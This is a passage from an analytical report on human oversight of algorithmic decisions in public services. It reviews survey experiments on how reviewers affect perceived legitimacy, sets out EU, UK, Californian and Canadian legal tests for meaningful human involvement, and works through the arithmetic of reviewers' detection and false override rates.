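Respondents rated the supervised algorithm above the human, but the two ratings are not directly comparable because the human vignettes contained no statement about oversight and different people rated them. The three algorithm ratings average about −7, close to the rating for human decisions, so respondents did not mark the algorithm down simply for being an algorithm. The final statement moved the average rating by 35 points.

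About 23 of those points separate notice from neither notice nor oversight. Some of that gap may be a penalty for secrecy, since the vignettes stated outright that the organisation provided neither. Few real agencies would announce this, so comparing oversight with notice is the fairer test of an overseer's value.

Waldman and Martin call a gain in perceived legitimacy a "legitimacy dividend" and a loss a "legitimacy penalty". Using regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of each detail from the others, they estimated that an overseer raised an algorithm's legitimacy rating by 11.08 points compared with notice alone. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.80 points. An algorithm that was wrong 30 per cent of the time but had an overseer would therefore be rated about the same as one that was wrong 20 per cent of the time and came only with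 notice.

That figure is an average, and an overseer makes up for less error when errors are rare. The mean rating for algorithms fell by almost 18 points as the error rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but by only 6 points as it rose from 40 to 50 per cent. At the lower error rates, which any real office would hope for, an overseer made up for about six percentage points of error.

Respondents judged mistakes more harshly when people made them than when the algorithm did. The same ten-point rise in errors lowered human decision-makers' scores by 14.84 points. Using browsing data lowered their scores by 22.76 points, compared with 8.33 for the algorithm. Waldman and Martin suggest that people put considerable faith in machines, which may protect algorithms from scrutiny they need.

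### Higher stakes, larger dividend

Waldman and Martin found that an overseer tended to help more as decisions became more important, the opposite of what they had expected. The table below shows the results for each decision and how critical 400 other people thought it was in someone's life. The last column shows the overseer's gain divided by the loss from errors.

| Decision | Importance | Overseer's gain over notice | Cost of ten more percentage points of error | Error the overseer offsets (percentage points) |
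|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | −8.0 | 2.34 | 12.07 | 2 |
| School funding | 42.3 | 8.68 | 10.14 | 9 |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | 16.77 | 10.53 | 16 |
| Health services | 66.9 | 12.72 | 10.26 | 12 |
| Parole | 66.2 | 18.98 | 11.06 | 17 |

For potholes, the gain from an overseer was too small to distinguish from chance. For parole, where an error meant that the wrong prisoner stayed in prison, the overseer made up for about 17 percentage points of error. People punished errors about equally across decisions, which also surprised the researchers, who had expected mistakes about parole to be punished more than mistakes about potholes.

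The importance of a decision does not fully explain how much people value an overseer, since they valued one more for police patrols than for health services. People may most want a human present when the state can restrict their liberty, as it can in both patrols and parole, but five decisions are too few to tell.

Respondents favoured decisions overseen by a professional, but they were not told what powers this person had, how much time they spent on each case, or whether the oversight worked. Waldman and Martin call this "human-in-the-loop", though the professional could equally have been on the loop or over it. In their sample vignettes the overseer is a "privacy professional", who may not be trained to judge who is safe to release from prison.

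The researchers also drew the stated error rate independently of whether there was an overseer, so the overseer earned the extra points without reducing the number of mistakes in the vignette. The vignettes did not say whether the errors remained after oversight, so respondents may have expected the professional to correct some of them. That would be a natural expectation, but real reviewers may not meet it.

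These exact numbers may not hold for the public at large. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about half were under 35. They earned $1.70 for rating 30 vignettes, at about 20 seconds each. The sample was not meant to be nationally representative, and respondents decided for themselves what "legitimate" meant. None of the vignettes described discrimination. Respondents were also judging what happened to strangers, and a prisoner who had just been denied parole might care less about the overseer and more about the result.

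### Companies get less credit

The same two researchers found no such benefit for private firms. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine Mechanical Turk surveys of 384 to 538 respondents each. The vignettes described programs that choose online advertisements, suggest songs, take down videos, select job applicants and settle insurance claims. When a vignette gave only the decision and the safeguard, an overseer lowered the rating by 6.49 points compared with notice. In two later surveys that also described the outcome, the difference was about zero.

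A right of appeal to a review board worked better, particularly when the outcome was bad. Decisions with bad outcomes averaged −4.07 without any safeguard and 17.89 in a survey that offered an appeal. The average for good outcomes rose only slightly, from 33.23 to 35.83. One plausible reason is that an appeal lets the affected person challenge a bad decision, whereas an overseer works out of sight and may never look at the case.

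Respondents found decisions unacceptable when the program used a person's race, and allowing an appeal did little to change that. Ratings for bad outcomes averaged −43.59 without an appeal and −33.17 with one. Respondents also rejected good outcomes that depended partly on race, rating them −34.18 on average.

The two studies cannot establish that people trust a government's overseer more than a company's, because they also differ in their decisions, wording and details. Martin and Waldman had considered the possibility that people would discount procedures they saw as serving the company's own interests. The studies do show that naming an overseer does not guarantee approval.

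### Mixed decisions compared with human ones

In these vignettes, the program made the decision even when it had an overseer. In politics, an algorithm would more likely make a proposal that elected or appointed officials then adopt. An experiment on the European Union's budget compared this arrangement with decisions by politicians alone and by AI alone. The 572 respondents, recruited from a German online panel, all saw the same chart of how the EU divides its money, but they read different accounts of who had decided on the division.

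They then rated three aspects of legitimacy on five-point scales. "Input" legitimacy is whether citizens can influence a decision, "throughput" legitimacy is whether the process is fair and appropriate, and "output" legitimacy is whether the decision achieves its goals and deserves acceptance. AI alone scored lower than politicians alone on all three. The gap was about half a point for citizens' influence and a third of a point for the process. Respondents were also less willing to accept the AI's budget, although it was identical to the politicians' budget.

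Giving politicians the final say removed most of this penalty. The mixed process scored about the same as politicians deciding alone for both procedure and results, but a quarter of a point lower for citizens' influence. Even politicians deciding alone scored only 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' influence.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, used a similar design for a more concrete question: where Germany should build onshore wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 people in summer 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had disrupted energy supplies. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a council of citizens did. A regional authority had the final say in both.

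The result was much the same as for the EU budget. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower for citizens' influence, again on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference in the fairness of the process, its expected results or acceptance of the decision. The lower score for influence is hard to attribute to AI, because the alternative was a citizens' council, an unusually direct way of consulting the public. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a comparison with ordinary planning procedures might produce a smaller gap. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much difference the authority's approval made.

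Half of the respondents also read a statement by Germany's economics minister that presented energy as a weapon. The researchers thought a sense of emergency might make people either more tolerant of AI or more insistent that an identifiable human take responsibility. The statement had no detectable effect either way, but this was a fairly weak test because many people who had not read the statement already saw the matter as one of national security.

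People's existing views mattered far more than who had proposed the sites. Those who liked wind power were much more likely to accept the decision, and those with more trust in politicians or in AI also tended to rate it higher. An office that studies public reactions to its algorithm may therefore learn mostly what people think of the policy.

### How much the human does

A human who makes the final decision may investigate carefully or just click a button. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested whether people care about the difference. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked how fair the procedures were in three cases: a police search of everyone in a small area, admission to a school, and the placement of refugees in towns where they were likely to find work. Each participant read about one of four procedures in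 all three cases.

| Procedure | Fairness (1 to 7) | Expected accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm advises, and the human always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm advises, and the human only sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Respondents rated the procedure with a thorough reviewer clearly highest. The third row describes something close to rubber-stamping, the approval of outputs without judging them. Respondents read that the decision in this procedure would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", yet they still rated it above full automation. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of a human working without an algorithm.

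The gap between full automation and thorough review was 0.56 points. Adding a reviewer who usually followed the machine closed 0.20 points of that gap, slightly more than a third. All these differences are small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale, so respondents found all the procedures broadly acceptable.

Expected accuracy explains part of the pattern. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for it, the advantage of thorough review over a human alone shrank and became only marginally significant. People seem to have liked the combination largely because they expected it to make better decisions. But the penalty for full automation stayed about the same, and respondents expected the algorithm alone and the human alone to be about equally accurate, so the penalty did not come simply from a belief that algorithms make more mistakes.

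People also form a view of the reviewer. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a system for detecting illegal holiday lets, modelled on one in Amsterdam. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Nineteen judged the decision-maker's ability by whether it was a machine, a person or both, and many thought a combination offered a computer's capacity to process data and a person's discretion.

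The researchers then surveyed 223 people online. Some read that the system automatically sent the owner a warning letter, and others read that a civil servant looked at the system's output and decided whether to send one. Respondents saw the version with a civil servant as more able and more benevolent. Neither the system's method (fixed rules or probabilities) nor its data source (public records or camera footage) had a clear effect of its own on how much integrity they saw in the decision-maker.

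Respondents who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also rated the process as fairer, and these perceptions appeared to explain the civil servant's effect on fairness ratings. This is the best evidence here that a reviewer's competence affects acceptance, but it is indirect because respondents inferred competence from the presence of a human. Yurrita and colleagues varied whether a civil servant made the decision and did not compare trained officials with untrained ones.

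Earlier experiments that Yurrita and colleagues review suggest that a human's presence alone is not always enough to make decisions seem fairer. In two of them, a human supervised either all of the algorithm's decisions or only those in which the system had low confidence, and fairness ratings did not differ significantly from those for full automation. The civil servant in the holiday-let survey had a larger role, because no letter went out until she had made a decision. That fits the idea that people value deeper human involvement, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

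People may want a reviewer partly because they want attention to their own case, which an explanation can also provide. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 Germans with decisions about refugees' accommodation, nursery places and university admission. The decisions came with no reasons, with only a reference to the applicable regulations or a general rule, or with an explanation of how the rule applied to the person concerned. Respondents generally considered automated decisions less fair than human ones. Individual explanations raised fairness ratings for both, but more for automated decisions, and in some cases nearly closed the gap without an overseer. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the experiment does not show whether a real system could explain its decisions as clearly.

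### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments have found that people sometimes want less human involvement. In Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan's laboratory study, *Ruled by Robots* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2022), participants earned money through tasks that depended on luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired the participants, who chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm.

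Fear of a prejudiced human did not explain the preference. The researchers tested this by giving the human decision-maker a possible reason to discriminate. After seeing the results, participants viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably. Their satisfaction depended mainly on how much money they received and whether the division followed a recognisable principle of fairness, even one they did not share. They reacted strongly against divisions that followed no such principle.

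This experiment put participants' own earnings at stake, which most vignettes do not. It also separates which decision-maker people would choose in advance from how they feel about the decision afterwards. Surveys can easily confuse the two, but they can differ, since a claimant might choose the algorithm and then resent its refusal.

Unequal treatment by officials does seem to matter in other studies. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were under-represented in the local police. They also cite Nagtegaal's finding that public employees considered algorithms fairer than humans for simple tasks, but humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. Human discretion is worth less when the task leaves little room for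 it, and people who expect it to work against them may not want it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's Health Code combined an algorithm's assessment of each person's risk with the discretion of local officials. *Power in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, examines how people judged an order to quarantine when they were confident that they posed no risk. Respondents were less likely to call the order reasonable if human officials had been involved than if it came from a data model alone, even after adjusting for trust in local and central government.

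Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, a status that limits access to public services in Chinese cities, were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party were more likely to favour human involvement. *Power in the Loop* attributes the difference to disadvantaged people expecting discrimination from officials and party members expecting to benefit from connections and flexibility. This explanation fits the pattern well, but there could be other causes.

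The finding complicates the advice to add a human wherever the stakes are high. Quarantine seriously restricts liberty, much like the parole decisions for which Americans valued an overseer most. But the American vignettes described a "professional" with no history or local connections, while Chinese respondents were thinking of officials they might have dealt with. People may support human oversight in general but object to the particular officials who would provide it.

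### Why oversight that does nothing can win approval

These experiments suggest that an office that wants the public to accept its algorithm should make fewer errors. Where a lot is at stake, it should also name an overseer, unless the people affected distrust its staff. It should describe someone who examines every case and seems competent to do so. Fewer errors would help claimants directly, but the office could follow the rest of this advice just by changing how it describes its process.

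People who read a vignette or a refusal letter may learn that a professional oversees the decision, but they cannot watch her work, so they judge the oversight by its description. Approving of it in advance is sensible, because it is reasonable to expect that a person hired to look for mistakes will find some. But they will approve equally of a reviewer who catches half of the errors and one who catches none if the office describes both in the same words.

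Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that even a more honest description would not remove this credit entirely. Their respondents knew that the human usually relied on the algorithm and still preferred this arrangement to a machine nobody could override. Some may have valued the possibility of an exception, or having a person who could answer for the decision. Those are reasonable things to want, but they are different from catching errors, and a single rating of fairness or legitimacy cannot separate them.

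This gives offices a bad incentive. Suppose the benefits office's algorithm decided 20 per cent of its 10,000 monthly claims wrongly. Halving the errors might require better data, a new model and more staff. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, cutting the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent added almost 18 points, and having an overseer added about 11. The office could therefore get around 60 per cent of the benefit to its reputation by appointing one overseer and announcing it. If the overseer approved every decision the algorithm made, the office would still make 2,000 wrong decisions a month.

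None of these experiments told respondents what share of the errors the reviewer caught. Researchers could easily add that figure to a vignette, which would show how much of the added acceptance from human review remains when people learn that the reviewer catches no errors.

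## What the law counts as real human involvement

People who read that a professional oversees an algorithm cannot tell whether she checks anything. Courts and regulators can demand records and question staff, but they first need a definition of real involvement. Legislators have taken two approaches. One restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a person. The other requires effective human oversight of risky systems, whoever makes the final decision.

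In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made without a human, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight. Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a gate, but argue that Article 14 calls for someone in the corrective role. Meeting one requirement therefore does not guarantee meeting the other.

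### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers the refusal of a benefit claim but not a song recommendation. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that the article works as a general prohibition, although it is worded as a right.

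An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When the basis is a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. A benefits office would normally need such a law, because people who depend on the office can hardly refuse consent.

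Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017, a decision is still "solely" automated if a human reviewer routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. This rules out a literal reading of "solely", which would let an office escape the prohibition by having a clerk click a button. For a reviewer to count, she must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. Levitina notes that the same standard applies to a review before the decision and to one that the affected person requests afterwards.

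### A score that the bank follows

The guidelines cover a reviewer inside the organisation that decides. In *SCHUFA*, a case from December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a decision split between two companies. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for the applicant. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

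The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, only the bank would have been answerable to the applicant, and it generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by leaving the last step of a decentralised decision to someone else. A contractor that scores benefit claims for dozens of local offices might legally be the decision-maker, even if each office signs its own letters. But the court did not specify how often a customer must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An office that departs from the score in a fifth of cases would be much harder to classify than SCHUFA's customers.

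### Uber's drivers

Dutch judges have disagreed about how much reviewers must do. Several drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. The district court ruled in 2021 that the decisions were not fully automated, since a team of Uber employees in Kraków had investigated the cases its software flagged. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2023 because Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a company that relies on reviewers needs evidence of what they did.

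In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a simpler case. It began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud. It also deactivated accounts, some permanently, because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Even a temporary block counted as a significant effect, because a driver without an account cannot earn from rides.

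Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber also says people now take part in these decisions. If so, anyone who examines the new process will have to determine whether those people affect the decisions, a harder question that divided the Amsterdam courts.

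### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

If the benefits office openly automates its refusals, it must find a law that authorises this, provide the safeguards in that law and tell claimants broadly how the system works. Suppose a second office employs a clerk to approve the same refusals and claims that none of these duties apply. If the regulator accepts this, a claimant there is worse off than one at the first office, because she gets the same refusal without the protections that come with an automated decision.

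A claimant may not find out that an algorithm was involved. Levitina points out that organisations can use a narrow reading of Article 22 to avoid telling people about automation, which makes breaches almost impossible to detect. Uber's drivers at least knew that something had locked them out of their accounts, but a claimant whose refusal letter carries an official's name has much less reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved.

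Levitina proposes that organisations always disclose automation and explain how much the human contributes. This would remove one advantage of adding a nominal reviewer. It would also give claimants something they could check, since an office that describes a full review in its letters may have to prove that one took place.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 that concerned the contract exception rather than what counts as human involvement. It would have let an organisation treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. A bank, for example, could have used the exception more easily to automate loan refusals. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft that marks governments' changes to the proposal, includes the Commission's wording.

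National governments then began to retreat from the idea. *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the first Council compromise had dropped the change to Article 22. That draft was not final, because any amendment also needs the European Parliament's agreement. In the summer of 2026 the Council and Parliament adopted separate amendments, but those concern the AI Act and do not change Article 22.

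### Britain and California define the human

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The more the outcome depends on a score, the harder it is to argue that the reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

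Britain also made it easier to make decisions without a human. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions mainly for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation may fully automate most other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This weakens the old protection, but it also gives organisations less reason to pretend that a human decides, because such decisions no longer have to fit one of three exceptions to be fully automated.

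Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Depending on the minister, these regulations could close or widen the loophole for nominal reviewers.

Some organisations fall under these rules without realising it. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without knowing it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

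Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, wants stronger protection. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called British law in this area "patchy and confused" and warned that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee also concluded that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

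*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a commentary by a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. The committee's recommendations are not law. The government had two months to respond, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

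California's privacy regulations contain a more exact definition. They apply to businesses, not government agencies, and cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Human involvement counts only if the person who decides meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
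- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that fails any of these conditions is using automated decision-making technology. From 1 January 2027 it must notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Meeting all three conditions avoids these duties, so California's rules give businesses the same incentive to add a human reviewer as EU law does. The advantage of California's rules is that the second condition covers what the reviewer does with the case, so a well-trained manager with full authority does not count if she looks only at the score.

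### Oversight whoever decides

The duties in Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, still apply when a clerk is added to the process. The article covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

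The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. A provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
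| Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | She knows that the model handles irregular incomes badly and can see when refusals suddenly rise |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even against the evidence | Training and the design of the screen remind her that a high score can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 0.8 is an estimate and not a finding of fraud |
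| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can pay a claim that the model would refuse |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt a batch of letters without losing the claims behind them |

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other uses, Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual decisions, so a supervisor on the loop may be enough.

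Most of these duties fall on the provider, but Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the provider builds a working override but the office deploying the system sets a quota that leaves staff no time to use it, the office is more likely than the provider to be in breach.

The AI Act exempts a system on its list of high-risk uses from the high-risk label if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. A model that estimates a claimant's likelihood of fraud therefore doesn't qualify, even if its provider argues that it merely prepares files for an official. Providers who use the exemption must still document their assessment and register the system.

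Article 14 also sets no minimum share of a system's wrong outputs that a reviewer must notice and correct. It requires effective oversight, but its five points describe what the overseer must be able to do. An office could train its staff and give them working controls, yet still miss most errors. Whether such an office complies will depend partly on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively", which they have had no chance to do because the duties do not apply yet.

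### When the duties begin

The original AI Act would have applied Article 14 to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI systems inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

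Sources differ on when the EU adopted this regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. But the text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Journal on 24 July.

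The law is more lenient with systems already in use. If a private bank introduces a credit-scoring model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to it. Public authorities are exempt only until 2 August 2030. The benefits office could therefore launch a model in 2027 and run it for almost three years before it had to comply with Article 14.

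The European Union also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that the people operating their AI systems knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. The stricter wording of Article 26 still applies to overseers of high-risk systems. For systems inside regulated products, the Commission may limit some AI Act duties, including those in Article 14, where product law offers equivalent protection. This clause appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

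### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's federal government combines the two designs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess a system before they use it and assign it one of four impact levels. The levels range from I, for decisions with little or no impact whose effects are brief and reversible, to IV, for decisions with very high impact whose effects are irreversible. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

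A Canadian department cannot avoid the directive by adding a clerk, because the directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision. But a department can still gain by understating a system's impact, since a human doesn't have to make the decision at lower impact levels. Requiring more human involvement as impact rises also fits Waldman and Martin's finding that people tend to approve more of an overseer when the stakes are higher.

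The scale is sensible if human attention is scarce, but a decision with a small average effect can be serious for a particular person. A two-week delay that would inconvenience a claimant with savings may mean eviction for one without. If the department places the system at Level II, the claimant without savings has no guarantee that a person will consider her circumstances before the decision.

### An official who approves 98 per cent

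The table shows how an official at the benefits office would probably fare under each set of rules if she approved 98 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations and spent less than a minute on each. The California entry is for an official at a lender instead, and the AI Act entry applies once the high-risk duties have taken effect.

| Rule | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and actual influence after considering the relevant data | Her overrides suggest authority, but decisions she approved without reading the file may still be solely automated |
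| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | Doubtful if the score settles nearly every case. The office would then owe the claimant safeguards, and tighter limits would apply to health data |
| California | Understanding the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and authority | She does not count if she had no time to look at the other information |
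| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the design and working conditions allow effective oversight | Her approval rate is no breach by itself, but a quota that prevents her from checking files probably is |
| Canada's directive | Impact level and who makes the final decision | At Levels I and II the department does not need her. At Levels III and IV she formally makes the decision, though she may not be exercising any judgement |

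A high approval rate is limited evidence of how well an official reviews decisions, because it can come from a lazy reviewer or an accurate algorithm. An official who approves 98 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations on 10,000 claims overrides 200 of them. If the algorithm made 500 mistakes, she could have corrected at most 200, or 40 per cent. If it made only 100, at least 100 of her overrides rejected correct recommendations.

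The time spent on each file is more revealing, though how much is enough also depends on the case. A minute is enough to confirm that an applicant is below the minimum age, but not to compare six months of payslips with a tenancy agreement. A regulator would want to know which documents the official opened, whether her overrides came from her own reading or from claimants' phone calls, and whether her manager discouraged overrides. These legal tests depend on evidence of how officials behave in practice.

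An average can also hide the decision that a court has to judge. Article 22 protects the individual subject to a decision, so an hour of careful review on one file does not help a claimant whose refusal the same official approved in ten seconds. If the score came from a contractor, the contractor's calculation could also be an automated decision under *SCHUFA*, because an official who follows the score 98 per cent of the time is probably drawing strongly on it.

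### What the official knew about the system

British public law contains an older test that is not specific to automation. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had tried in 1976 to make a newly elected council carry out its predecessor's plan to reorganise local schools. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, set out what is now called the *Tameside* duty, which requires a public decision-maker to identify the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

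For the official who approves 98 per cent of recommendations, the relevant information would plausibly include some facts about the algorithm. She cannot sensibly decide how much weight to give a score if she has no idea how often it is wrong, what data it uses or which kinds of claim it handles badly. Even an official who spent half an hour on every file might fail this test if she treated the score as reliable and nobody in her department had ever checked whether it was.

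The duty is limited because judges largely let the public body decide how much to investigate, and they intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The official would not have to inspect the model's code or repeat the tests herself for every claim. Her department could test the system once, keep the results up to date and clearly explain the system's weaknesses to her.

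South Wales Police used facial recognition software to look for wanted people in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that the force had breached a related duty, the statutory duty to consider equality, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, since people also make mistakes when recognising strangers.

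## Whether reviewers notice the algorithm's errors

A reviewer can improve an algorithm's decisions only if she can tell which ones are wrong. Two rates measure how well she does this. Her detection rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that she notices and corrects, and her false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she changes.

### Errors removed and errors added

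Call the algorithm's error rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*. If every claim ends in either payment or refusal, changing a wrong decision makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong. The errors that the reviewer misses then make up *p*(1 − *d*) of all decisions, and the errors that she introduces make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Adding them gives:

error rate after review = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

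The benefits office's algorithm gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, so *p* is 5 per cent. Suppose a clerk reviews every claim with a detection rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent. She corrects 200 of the 500 errors and misses 300. She also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190 errors. A month of review therefore reduces the office's wrong decisions from 500 to 490.

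A false override rate of 2 per cent sounds harmless, but there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. Review reduces the number of errors only if the clerk removes more than she adds, which means that *pd* must be larger than (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d* > *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

For this office the right-hand side is 2 per cent times 19, or 38 per cent, and the clerk's 40 per cent only just exceeds it.

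The required detection rate rises as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of cases, there are 99 correct decisions for each wrong one, and the clerk would need a detection rate of 198 per cent, which is impossible. Even if she caught all 100 errors in 10,000 cases, she would add 198 of her own. With her actual detection rate of 40 per cent, she would leave 258 errors, more than twice as many as the algorithm made. An office that buys a better algorithm and keeps the same review could therefore end up with more mistakes than if it had dropped the review.

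In practice neither rate is fixed. A clerk who knew the algorithm was nearly always right might override it less often, which would lower both rates.

### When some errors do more harm

A simple count of errors gives the same weight to a family wrongly losing its rent money as to a person wrongly receiving a payment. Suppose 250 of the algorithm's 500 errors are wrongful refusals and 250 are wrongful payments, and that a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. If a wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, the algorithm alone causes 1,500 units.

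A lenient clerk and a strict clerk can each leave the office with 490 errors but cause different amounts of harm. The lenient clerk, who only changes refusals to payments, corrects 200 wrongful refusals and adds 190 wrongful payments, which reduces the harm to 690 units. The strict clerk, who only changes payments to refusals, corrects 200 wrongful payments and adds 190 wrongful refusals, which raises the harm to 2,250 units.

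The condition for useful review accounts for harm if we multiply its right-hand side by the harm of an added error divided by the harm of a corrected one. For the lenient clerk this ratio is one fifth. With an algorithm that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she needs to detect just under 40 per cent of its errors instead of an impossible 198 per cent. Reviewing a very accurate algorithm can therefore be worthwhile if the review targets the most harmful kind of error. But someone with the authority to do so has to decide that a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment.

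### Skill and suspicion

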